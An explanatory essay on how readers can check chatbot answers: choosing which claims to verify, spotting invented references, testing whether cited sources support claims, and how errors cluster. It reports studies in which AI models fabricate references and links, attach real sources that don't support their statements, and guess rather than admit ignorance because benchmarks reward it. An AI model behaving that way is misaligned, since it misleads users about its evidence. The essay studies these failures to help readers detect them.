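Checking the easy claims also leaves fifteen unchecked claims that are less accurate, on average, than the whole answer. Five are well known and ten are obscure, and their average accuracy is 74%. A reader who assumes they are as accurate as the checked claims would expect 93%, which is 19 points too high.

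The bias reverses when an easy check fails. Models rarely get well-known facts wrong, so an error about one is a worse sign than an error about something obscure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careful answers are correct about a well-known fact 99.5% of the time and careless ones 95%. A pass raises the probability that the answer is careful from 70% to only 71%, but a failure lowers it to 19%.

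### Comparing ways to choose

| What the reader checks | What a pass supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The easiest claims | Very little beyond other well-known facts | Nearly every answer passes |
| Claims drawn at random | A ceiling on the error rate among the claims in the draw | Needs many checks, and leaves out what the reader can't check |
| The most obscure claim that the reader can settle | The reliability of the other claims, if errors share a cause | Good answers often fail too |
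| The last claim | Slightly more than a pass on the first | Position is a weak guide |
| The central claim | The conclusion itself | Often expensive or impossible |

A reader who has time for only one or two checks learns more from an obscure detail than from a famous one. If careful answers get an obscure detail right 90% of the time and careless ones 50%, one pass raises the probability that the answer is careful from 70% to 81%. In the earlier example, that increase took three passes. A failure lowers the probability from 70% to 32%, a smaller drop than after an error about a well-known fact, because careful answers also contain some mistakes about obscure details.

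In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) describes asking new models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o's answer was right that the contest existed but gave invented names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges. Someone who checked only whether the contest existed would have accepted GPT-4o's answer.

What counts as obscure changes with each generation of models, so every leading system may now be able to answer a question that exposed a weak one last year. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions and sorted them into seven levels of difficulty. The strongest models get nearly everything right on the two easiest levels. GPT-5 scored 44% on the sixth level and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 67%, but the best models still scored only 22 to 28% on the seventh. Li set the levels by which of six reference models could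 answer each question, so scores were bound to fall from level to level, but that doesn't explain the rise between models on the same level.

Asking the chatbot to suggest claims to check probably won't help much. When Li had GPT-5 write questions at a range of difficulties, about 82% of them fell in the two easiest levels, regardless of the difficulty requested. A more promising choice is a detail that few pages repeat but one authoritative page settles, such as the page numbers of a little-cited paper or the year a small museum opened. The reader should pick it before searching, because otherwise they are likely to drop claims that prove hard to settle.

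The last claim in an answer is a somewhat harder test than the first, since ul Islam and colleagues' small models were right about 51.3% of the first facts requested but only 30.1% of the fifth. Readers who would otherwise always start at the top could reasonably check the last claim instead. But it has no particular connection with the conclusion, and in many answers the last sentence only repeats an earlier one.

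If readers can confirm an answer's central claim from an independent source, they don't need to infer its accuracy from other parts of the answer, and it doesn't matter how reliable the chatbot is or how carefully it answered. But readers often can't check the central claim, such as the cost of the heat pump over fifteen years.

The reader can often check one of the claims on which the conclusion depends, which settles that claim and gives evidence about the others. In the earlier example of careful and careless answers, the chance that four unchecked claims were all right was 77%. If the advice depends on those four, finding an unrelated date correct raises the chance to 79%. Verifying one of the four raises it to 83%, because only three remain in doubt. The reader would have to find three unrelated dates correct to raise it as much. Verifying two of the four raises it to 89%, and verifying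 all four leaves none in doubt.

Auditors do something similar when they make large invoices more likely to be selected than small ones. The owner of the old house might reasonably not check the year the grant scheme opened, spend two minutes checking the size of the grant, and pay a heating engineer to look at the radiators.

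## References that do not exist

The simplest way to check a citation is to see whether the cited work exists. Early chatbots made up references so often that it became their best-known fault, and some of those references ended up in court filings and published papers.

### How a model produces one

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot, with search switched off, for a paper on heat pumps in old houses. The model writes the reference one piece at a time. Its training text contained millions of reference lists, so it reproduces their form almost perfectly, along with the surnames, journals and title words that usually go with the subject. But the title of a particular paper can't be worked out from its subject, so the model can write it only if it memorized the title in training. Otherwise, it still continues with likely words, each narrowing the choice for the next, and may join a real author and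 a real journal to a title that nobody has ever used.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this statistically. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. They prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting an even mix of the two, apart from correction terms that are usually small. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, which lets them sort spellings well. But if a model can do no better than chance at telling a person's real birthday from a false one, because birthdays follow no pattern, it will be wrong nearly every time it writes one.

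How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the number of facts that appear once indicates how many facts the training text missed. *Innovation* (2026) summarizes the earlier theory as saying that a model whose probabilities match how often things occur must produce falsehoods at roughly the rate at which new facts would turn up.

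In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. They got three different titles, all believable for his field and all wrong. GPT-4o dated the dissertation to 2002, DeepSeek placed it at Harvard in 2005 and Llama at MIT in 2007. The correct year was 2001. There are so many possible titles that a blind guess almost never matches a real one, whereas a blind guess at a birthday is right one time in 365.

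Published papers are a harder case for this theory, because their titles are not especially rare. They appear on authors' websites and in several indexes that aim to be complete. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, concluded that there is no statistical reason a model must invent references, except perhaps to very recent papers. They suggested limited capacity as another cause, since the parameters have to store much besides titles. That would fit the results of Zhong and colleagues, whose models failed on nearly all little-cited papers even though those papers were in public indexes. A title probably has to appear often enough for the model to retain it, and two or three times may not be enough.

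None of this explains why the model doesn't say that it can't name a paper. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses, for example, nine points. The same guess would then lose 8.5 points on average, and answering would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% likely to be right.

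Whether the user asks for references also matters. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put the same topics to ten models with and without a request for references. None of the 3,030 responses to questions without that request contained a formal citation. A reader who demands ten sources from a chatbot without search therefore risks getting fabricated ones.

### Invented works and damaged records

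Some references that fail a check are completely invented. Others refer to a real work but have a wrong year, a missing author or a garbled title, and a reader can usually still find and read that work.

Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 by how closely its title, authors and year matched the best record in three scholarly databases, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Of the references that failed, 58% scored between 65 and 79. He had another model search the web for 75 of these, and it classified 71 as real. Another 31% scored between 50 and 64, and he interprets these as corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. He concludes that models mostly distort real works instead of inventing new ones. That seems right for the references scoring 65 to 79, but less certain for those scoring 50 to 64, because papers in one field share much of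 their vocabulary and an invented title can resemble a real one by chance.

Models with web search also make errors in bibliographic records. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, only 50.9% of records were correct in every field. Some errors affected a single field, such as the page numbers. In other records, the author, title and venue were all wrong, so the record described a different paper from the one requested. If that paper exists, the reference passes an existence check despite being wrong.

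### Checking whether a work exists

A reader can check a reference fully by opening the link or DOI, searching for the exact title, and comparing the authors, journal and year with the record. If nothing turns up, the reader can look at the author's list of publications or the journal issue's contents page.

The title search works well in fields with good indexes. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used it in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* to label computer science references written by GPT-4 as real or not. They counted a title as real if an exact search on Bing found anything. Four computer scientists then checked 100 of the titles by hand. One agreed with every label and the other three agreed with 99.

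A reference can fail the check and still be genuine. Among the references in published papers that Xu and colleagues checked by hand, 1,301 were real papers that their software had missed, and another 490 were websites, code repositories and similar sources that scholarly indexes don't cover. Errors in extracting text from a PDF can also garble a title. Sometimes the reference itself gives the wrong title for a real paper. Sixteen papers cited AugMix, a well-known work, under a title it never had, and Xu and colleagues traced the mistake to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers.

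A fabricated reference can also appear in Google Scholar, which lists some works only because other papers cite them. Xu and colleagues found a 2018 article on computer hardware listed there, but they could find no copy of it, and its volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal. A listing with no available copy is therefore weak evidence that a paper exists.

A failed search is stronger evidence that a reference is invented when its source invents references often. Xu and colleagues checked 400 model-written references that their software had rejected, and 392 were bad. Of the references the same software rejected in published papers, only 29% were bad. About half of all the models' references were bad, compared with about 1 in 3,000 in published papers. Suppose a check always catches an invented reference and wrongly rejects 1% of real ones. If half of all references are invented, 99%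 of rejections are correct. If 5% are invented, 84% are correct, and if 0.5% are invented, only a third are correct. As chatbots invent fewer references, a larger share of failed searches will be false alarms.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links by requesting each page automatically and looking up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link as invented if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed. This can overcount inventions, because the archive lacks some real pages. Many publishers also refuse automated requests. In one part of the study, 7% to 17% of links were refused this way, depending on the model, and nearly all of these pages opened in an ordinary browser.

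A person clicking a link will rarely have that last problem, but should still look up a dead link in the archive and then search for the title, because a model can give the wrong address for a real article.

Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is unreliable. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked whether each was real. The models were right 38% of the time on average, while random guessing would average 50%. However, the researchers used an intermediary service to turn on web search, and could not be sure that it worked as it does in the companies' own products.

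### How often models invent references

The most frequently quoted figures are now out of date. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. According to Naser's summary, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Three audits from 2026 cover later models.

| Audit | Task | Share counted as invented |
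|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models list a fixed number of references in 40 areas of computer science | 14% to 95% |
| Naser | 10 models list references in four academic fields | 11% to 57%, or 9% to 24% with looser matching |
| Rao and colleagues | 8 models with web search answer research questions, with links | 3% to 9% of links |
| Rao and colleagues | 2 deep research agents answer the same questions | 3.5% and 13% of links |

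These ranges depend heavily on the design of each test. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 invented 14.2% of its references, while Naser found 28.9% for the same model. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, while Naser also counted authors and years. His figure drops to 14.0% with his looser threshold.

The instructions matter as well. When Xu and colleagues required an exact number of references and forbade an empty list, GPT-5 invented 50.9% of its references. The smaller GPT-5-mini invented only 11.4% in Naser's test, but it gave about half as many references as most of the other models. A model that can stop when it can't recall any more papers is less likely to invent them, though neither study tested this directly. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline that may not reflect ordinary use.

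Newer models don't always do better. In Naser's test, the rate fell from 45% with GPT-4o-mini to 11% with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% to 57% between two generations of Anthropic's small Haiku model.

In both studies, models invented a larger share of references to recent work. Xu and colleagues found that 28% of the references dated 2000 were invented, and that the share rose steadily to 99% for those dated 2025. This is partly because the models' training text contained few papers from 2025. But models also write the dates, so they may also tend to put recent dates on invented works. Naser varied the request and found that 74% of references were invented when models were asked for "recent and influential" work, compared with 55% for "seminal and foundational" work. The share was higher for recent work in all ten models.

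The rate also varied widely by subject. Xu and colleagues found averages ranging from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. Naser found rates of 27% in artificial intelligence and 50% in structural engineering, a difference he attributes to how much of each field's literature is freely available online.

Rao and colleagues' audit is the closest to how people now use chatbots, because its systems could search the web. These systems invented links at much lower rates. Google's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and then writes a long report, had the highest rate. It produced about 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them led to pages with no sign of ever having existed, or about 15 invented links per report. OpenAI's agent produced about 41 links per question and invented 3.5% of them, or one to two per report. Rao and colleagues suggest that some agents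 assemble addresses from patterns in the pages they have read, while others may cite only pages they have visited. They couldn't look inside the systems to confirm this.

They also put 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields to three newer models from late 2025 or earlier. About 8% of the links were dead, but the main results don't separate invented links from pages that had disappeared. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4% in mathematics and 17% in medicine. When the researchers gave the three models a tool for testing links before answering, confirmed dead links fell below 1% for each. Companies could build the same step into their products, so systems released since then may have lower rates.

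### Asking the same question again

A reader can also test references without looking anything up, by asking the chatbot the same question several times. Titles the model learned in training tend to reappear, while invented ones usually change from one answer to the next because many different titles would be plausible.

Xu and colleagues measured this with a stability score:

> stability = 1 − (number of different titles ÷ total number of references)

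If 100 references from repeated runs contain 49 different titles, the score is 0.51. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for its real references and 0.04 for its invented ones, so 100 invented references contained about 96 different titles. Real references scored higher than invented ones for all 13 models, but the gap varied. DeepSeek scored 0.58 for real references and 0.23 for invented ones, so it repeated some of its invented titles.

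Naser ran each request three times. Of the references that a model gave only once, 28.6% matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. The odds that a reference is real are therefore 8 to 1 if it recurs and 0.4 to 1 if it appears once, a twentyfold difference. Similarly, 16.5% of titles that only one model gave were real, compared with 95.6% of titles given by three or more models.

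In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three Llama 2 models by having each write 1,000 titles and then asking it, in three separate sessions, who wrote each one. They then had the same model measure how much the author lists overlapped. They borrowed the method from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions because two people who made up a story together may both say yes to the same leading question. In their example, a model asked twice about one title named two completely different sets of authors. The models often gave inconsistent authors for invented titles and often correctly recalled who wrote the real ones.

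This test favours famous works, since the titles that recurred most often for Xu and colleagues were landmark papers such as the one that introduced U-Net, a widely used method for analysing medical images. A real but obscure paper may appear only once, so recurrence is stronger evidence that a reference is real than non-recurrence is that it is fake. Each attempt also needs a new chat, because in the old one the model can copy its first answer. If the chatbot searches the web, a reference may recur only because the search engine returned the same page twice. For a single reference, searching for the title is quicker and more reliable. Repeating the question helps most when the list is long or when indexes cover the field badly.

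### What a pass is worth now

In the earlier example, 70% of answers were careful. The assumption most favorable to the existence check is that careful answers never contain invented references. Under that assumption, if one reference passes, the probability that the answer is careful is 70% divided by the share of all references that pass.

| Share of references invented | Probability of "careful" after one pass |
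|---|---|
| 18%, GPT-4 in 2023 | 85% |
| 13.3%, Google's deep research agent | 81% |
| 4.8%, average of the eight models with web search | 74% |
| 1%, about what a built-in link check might achieve | 71% |

In 2023, finding that a reference existed was fairly good evidence about the rest of the answer, at least under this generous assumption. For most systems with search, it now changes the estimate by a few points at most.

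Passing this check is also weak evidence when the chatbot has no search and the work is famous. In Naser's audit, the typical real reference a chatbot gave had about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100. Naming a landmark paper doesn't show that a model can accurately report what the paper found.

If an answer was supposed to rest on a search, a confirmed invented reference shows that the model wrote at least that reference without having the source. In four of the OpenAI models with search that Rao and colleagues tested, every dead link was invented, with no archived copy. They think this is a sign that the models were writing links without using the search results.

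## Real sources that do not support the claim

The sources that chatbots find by searching usually exist, so it is more useful to check whether a source contains what the answer attributes to it. Answers fail this check far more often, but it takes longer because the reader has to read at least part of the source.

### Ways a real source can fail

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSurvey*, built a system that writes literature surveys from a database of computer science papers. They examined 100 claims in its surveys that the cited papers didn't support. In 39 cases the citation had no proper connection with the claim, in 10 the claim misrepresented the paper, and in 51 it went further than the paper's findings. The proportions come from one system running on a small 2024 model, but readers still find all three problems, and some others, in AI answers.

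Sometimes a citation points to the wrong document. Wang and colleagues' system cited a paper as the source of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, when the paper only mentioned the law. *Prompt matters*, a test of chatbots' answers about a urological disease, has a separate category for links that lead to the information, but in a different document from the one cited.

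Other citations lead to a page on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that gave instructions for scheduling when Google's cloud service adds computers. The system cited a real page of Google's official documentation on the subject, but some of the commands it gave don't appear there.

Overgeneralisation is harder to see, because the source does support a narrower claim. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, the system claimed that progress in one method of training models also helps with another. The cited paper discussed the first method but not its effect on the second.

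A cited page can also contain the number in an answer but use it to measure something else. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, found that search engines struggled with questions such as how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child, her former group. Web pages readily give her career total, so if an answer used that number, a reader would find it on the page and might wrongly accept the claim. An answer can also turn a source's finding into a different one. One answer in the paper cites a NASA page for the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The page reports that researchers had used Webb to confirm such a planet for the first time.

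Finally, a claim may be true, and the source may even support it, although the model didn't get the claim from that source.

### Citations for what the model already knew

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the source supports the statement, and as faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote. For example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns one page stating that Berlin is the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. The model could have answered "Berlin" from memory and then looked for a page containing the word. Citing the nightlife page would be incorrect, while citing the first page would be correct but unfaithful, and the reader couldn't tell that citation from a faithful one.

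Systems that search for a source after writing a sentence produce unfaithful citations by design. Wallat and colleagues tested whether this also happens when the model has the documents available as it writes. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents, and gave it questions that people had typed into Google. They took short phrases from its answers, typically a name such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted them into other documents without any context. Then they asked the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered document for the same statement.

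When Wallat and colleagues inserted a bare phrase into a random document, the model repeated the statement in 936 cases and cited the doctored document in 116 of them (12%). The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else. Because a bare phrase isn't evidence for the statement, Wallat and colleagues conclude that the model often matches words instead of relying on what a document states.

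The researchers planted the phrases to provoke the behaviour, so these figures don't mean that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. A relevant document may also have contained some real support for the statement. The researchers assume that adding a phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, which they couldn't confirm without examining the model's internal workings. They tested one model, from 2024, and call for tests on others.

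An unfaithful citation doesn't undermine a claim that the source really supports, because the reader still has an outside source that agrees. But it is weaker evidence about the rest of the answer. If the model wrote the claim from memory and then matched a few words to a source, the supported citation doesn't show that the model reads its sources accurately, so the reader has less reason to trust its summary of a longer or more difficult document.

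### How to check whether a source supports a claim

1. Write down what the answer claims, including the quantity, the group it applies to and the date. A sentence may contain several claims and only one citation, and it isn't always clear which of them the citation covers.
2. Open the source and confirm that it is the document the answer names.
3. Search the page for the number or for an unusual word from the claim. If nothing turns up, try a synonym or another form of the figure, since "three units of heat" might appear as 2.9 or 290%.
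4. Read the whole paragraph or table around the match, and check that it concerns the same quantity and the same group. Liu and colleagues' annotators asked whether an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to this page, …", followed by the claim.
5. See whether the source reports its own finding or repeats somebody else's. If it repeats one, follow its reference.
6. Decide whether the source is good enough for the purpose.

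For the last step, *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, recommends checking the type of study, its age, the people it covered and the authority of the institution behind it. Chatbots differ in the sources they choose. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more unreliable ones on sensitive topics.

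Checking whether a source supports a claim usually takes longer than looking up a date. Liu and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes to assess a short answer with its citations. Hirsch and colleagues paid graduate students to judge single sentences from long AI reports against the notes behind them, and each sentence took about ten minutes. Even at two minutes a link, checking the roughly 113 links in an average report from Google's deep research agent would take nearly four hours. Software can do some of this checking.

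Some checks also need expertise, as with the heat pump trial, and even trained readers disagree. In Hirsch and colleagues' work, pairs of annotators reached an agreement score of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This is good by the usual standards, but a third person still had to settle the disagreements.

Many readers stop at the abstract, which can make an overgeneralised claim look sound. The field trial's abstract might give an average of three units of heat for all 700 homes, while a table on page nine shows a lower figure for old houses. Readers can also wrongly reject a citation because the abstract leaves out a detail that may be in the body of the paper.

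The model may not have seen more than the abstract either. Wang and colleagues' system planned its surveys from abstracts alone and wrote each part from about the first 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of the papers, roughly their first two or three pages. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested how much the amount of text matters for a small model that runs on a laptop. The model wrote summaries on 63 research questions, using papers found by search. The papers supported 45% of its cited claims when it saw only the first 400 characters of each, and 58% when it saw 1,500, about the length of an abstract. Most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters. An automatic judge scored the claims, and a second one confirmed the increase. Much larger models may rely less on how much text they see, but if an answer cites a paper behind a paywall, the system probably saw only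 the abstract.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Liu and colleagues defined two measures that later audits also use, with some variations. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statements they are attached to:

> citation precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations

Citation recall is the share of the answer's statements that their citations fully support:

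> citation recall = fully supported statements ÷ all statements that need support

The heat pump reply has six sentences and four sources. If all four sources support what the reply attributes to them, citation precision is 100%. The sentences about the radiators, the 4,000 kilowatt-hours and the overall saving have no source, so citation recall is 3 out of 6, or 50%. If the field trial covered only well-insulated homes, precision falls to 75% and recall to 33%.

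The reply's last sentence cites the trade association's guide for the boiler's lifespan and the consultancy for the price forecast. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do. Liu and colleagues count partly supporting citations towards precision in such cases, so both count here. They also require a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

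A reader who opens links is checking only citation precision, the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to. An answer could pass every such check while most of its statements, including the central claim, have no source. Neither precision nor recall, the share of statements that citations support, measures whether the statements are true.

Different measures sometimes share a name. Chaganti uses "citation precision" to mean the share of cited papers that also appear in the reference list of a published paper on the question. A model could score 100% on that measure while misreporting every paper it cites.

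### Audits of chatbots and search tools

Liu and colleagues carried out the first large audit in early 2023. They put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations, and 34 trained annotators judged the results. On average, 74.5% of citations supported their statements, and citations fully supported 51.5% of statements.

| Search engine, early 2023 | Citation precision | Citation recall |
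|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% |

YouChat had the least precise citations of the four engines but the highest ratings for usefulness, while Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest ratings. The gap in ratings was small, 4.62 against 4.34 out of 5, and four engines are too few to establish a rule. Still, Liu and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Engines that copied closely from web pages had more accurate citations, but the copied sentences didn't always answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate passages about biological evolution. All four products have since changed or closed, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

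*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a system that writes medical questions and collects models' answers with their sources. Because doctors' time is expensive, a language model judges whether the sources support each statement. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time about whether a source was relevant. A judge with 88% agreement is accurate enough to show a large problem, but not to rank models that score within a few points of each other. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the SourceCheckup audit found that working links didn't guarantee fully supported answers, even when the model could search.

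Researchers at Stanford found errors in 17% to 33% of the answers from commercial legal research tools, even though these tools search curated databases of cases and statutes. An answer may contain many citations, so this share of answers can't be compared directly with a share of citations.

### Deep research reports

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote long reports. For each citation, software tested whether the link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

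| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks the links and glances at the pages would find almost nothing wrong with any of these reports. This quick check also doesn't show which models get their facts right, because GPT-5.4 has the best links in the table and one of the lowest scores for facts.

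The scores in the last column are probably too low because the judge failed claims when the fact was missing from the page or the judge was uncertain, as well as when the page contradicted them. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which the model may not have intended. Onweller and colleagues checked 50 to 100 of the judgments by hand to calibrate the judge. They describe a set of 130 questions, but each model may have answered only 30 of them, because the share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of 1/30.

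They also report lower factual scores for providers whose models produce more citations. OpenAI's models produced the most and scored between 39% and 59%, while Anthropic's produced fewer and scored between 52% and 77%. They attribute this to models being more likely to mix up sources when combining many of them. The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation because it involves three companies that differ in many other ways, it includes no statistical test, and the companies' score ranges overlap.

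A second experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it varied the amount of searching within each model. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and similar steps from 2 to 150, the share of claims with support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. But at the highest limit, 99% of GPT-5.4's citations led to working pages on the right topic. In this test, the reports based on the most searching had the least reliable citations, though readers may take a long list of relevant sources as a sign of careful work.

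### Where the errors enter

Hirsch and colleagues investigated which part of a deep research system makes the mistakes. These systems divide the work among several AI agents, each a model with its own instructions. Some search the web, others take notes on the results, and one, called the orchestrator, writes the final report from the notes. Facts and citations can get lost each time text passes from one agent to the next.

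The researchers worked backwards from each faulty sentence in the final report. If the notes given to the orchestrator didn't support the sentence, or the orchestrator had dropped the citation, they attributed the error to the orchestrator. Otherwise, they ran the same test on the agent that had written the notes, and so on until they found the source of the error or reached the original web page. A language model made these judgments and matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences.

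Citation recall on 20 research questions was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, three leading open-source systems. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were statements that the agent's material didn't support. In most of the others, the material contained the information, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the notes gave no source.

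One AI-Q report stated what share of their money large public pension investors put into infrastructure, and cited an OECD survey that didn't support the figures. The figures were in other documents the system had found, but a note-writing agent had attached the wrong citation, and the orchestrator copied both the figures and the citation. A reader who finds a mismatch like this should check the answer's other sources before concluding that the claim is invented.

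That advice depends on the system, however. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of its errors were unsupported statements. It typically attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to its own internal notes, which readers can't open.

Agents made far fewer mistakes when they worked from one document than when they combined several. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts taken from a single page had lost important context, while 70.8% of the sampled sentences in the notes that drew on several pages contained an error. Because of this finding, Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts instead of the notes. On 50 questions, citation precision rose from 88% to 94% and recall from 65% to 70%, though the gain in recall is uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of about four points. A reader with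 time to check only one sentence against its sources is probably more likely to find an error in one that combines several sources than in one that summarises a single page.

### How often human authors make the same mistake

People also cite sources that don't support their claims. Medical researchers call these quotation errors and have studied them for decades. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated an error rate of 25.4%, with about half of the errors major. Less than a sixth of the problems it found were indirect references, where the cited paper only repeats a finding from another. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) extended the evidence to 46 studies and 32,000 quotations.

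*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, a 2017 recalculation, put the rate of quotation errors at 14.5%. Most of the difference from earlier figures comes from how errors were counted. Several earlier studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references. An article that cites a study four times and misreports it once has one error per reference but one error in four quotations. Errors per quotation is the better comparison for AI answers because audits of them usually judge each citation separately.

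By that measure, about 25% of citations from the engines of 2023 failed, compared with 14.5% for medical authors, but different people judged them by different rules. *AutoSurvey* offers a fairer comparison because Wang and colleagues applied the same automatic test to human and AI surveys. Surveys by human experts scored between 77% and 88% for citation precision, depending on length, and the system's surveys scored 77% or 78%. Either experts miscite quite often or the test rejects some good citations, or probably both. Onweller and colleagues didn't score any human reports, so it is unclear how far the models they tested fall below human authors.

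We can also use the human rate to estimate how much one failed support check should lower trust in an answer. Suppose, as before, that 70% of answers are careful, and that 85.5% of the citations in careful answers support their claims, the same rate as for medical authors. For the overall rate to match the 74.5% that Liu and colleagues measured, about 49% of the citations in careless answers must support their claims. One pass then raises the probability that an answer is careful from 70% to 80%, and one failure lowers it to 40%. For the average model with search, finding that a reference exists raised that probability only to 74%.

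## Whether errors in one part of an answer predict errors in the rest

The estimates so far assume that answers differ in carefulness, so an error in one claim makes the others less likely to be correct. How much less likely depends on error clustering, the tendency of errors to occur together in the same answer. Few researchers have measured this directly, and the closest studies cover different kinds of pairs: two facts about one topic, an answer and the reason given for it, or a sentence and its citation.

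### Five facts about one topic

The most direct evidence comes from ul Islam and colleagues, who had 16 small models each answer five questions about one topic in a single reply. Accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact to 30% on the fifth, but when a model got the first four right, it got the fifth right 57% of the time. Across the second to fifth facts, accuracy was about 45% after a correct fact and about 30% after a wrong one. After three wrong facts in a row, it was 24%.

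These figures convert into likelihood ratios. Here, a likelihood ratio is the probability of a check result if another claim is right, divided by its probability if that claim is wrong. Four correct facts raise the odds from 0.43 (a 30% chance) to 1.33 (a 57% chance), a ratio of about 3.1, or roughly 1.3 per fact. If accuracy falls evenly from one position to the next, it averages about 38% over the second to fifth facts. One correct fact then has a ratio of 1.3 for the next fact, and one wrong fact has a ratio of 0.7.

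In this test, correct facts changed the estimate more than errors did. Four correct facts raised the expected accuracy of the fifth by 27 points. Three errors in a row lowered the expected accuracy of the next fact by only about 9 points, because they can only come before the fourth or fifth fact, where the models averaged about 33% anyway. These models got most facts wrong, so this fits the earlier rule that the rarer result changes the estimate more.

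### Two explanations for the streaks

One possible explanation is that early errors cause later ones, because a language model continues from its own earlier text. The other is that the models know some topics better than others. ul Islam and colleagues took half their topics from heavily read Wikipedia pages and half from little-read ones. A model would tend to get several facts right about a famous subject and several wrong about an obscure one, even if no error affected the next.

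The researchers call the streaks momentum and interpret them as support for the idea that errors cause more errors. But differences between topics are enough to produce the same pattern. For example, streaks would appear if a model got 57% of facts right on half of the topics and 19% right on the other half, even if getting one fact right within a topic had no effect on getting the others right.

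| Facts before the one in question | Measured accuracy | Accuracy if only topics differ |
|---|---|---|
| The last one was right | 45% | 48% |
| The last one was wrong | 30% | 32% |
| The last three were wrong | 24% | 24% |
| All four were right | 57% | 57% |

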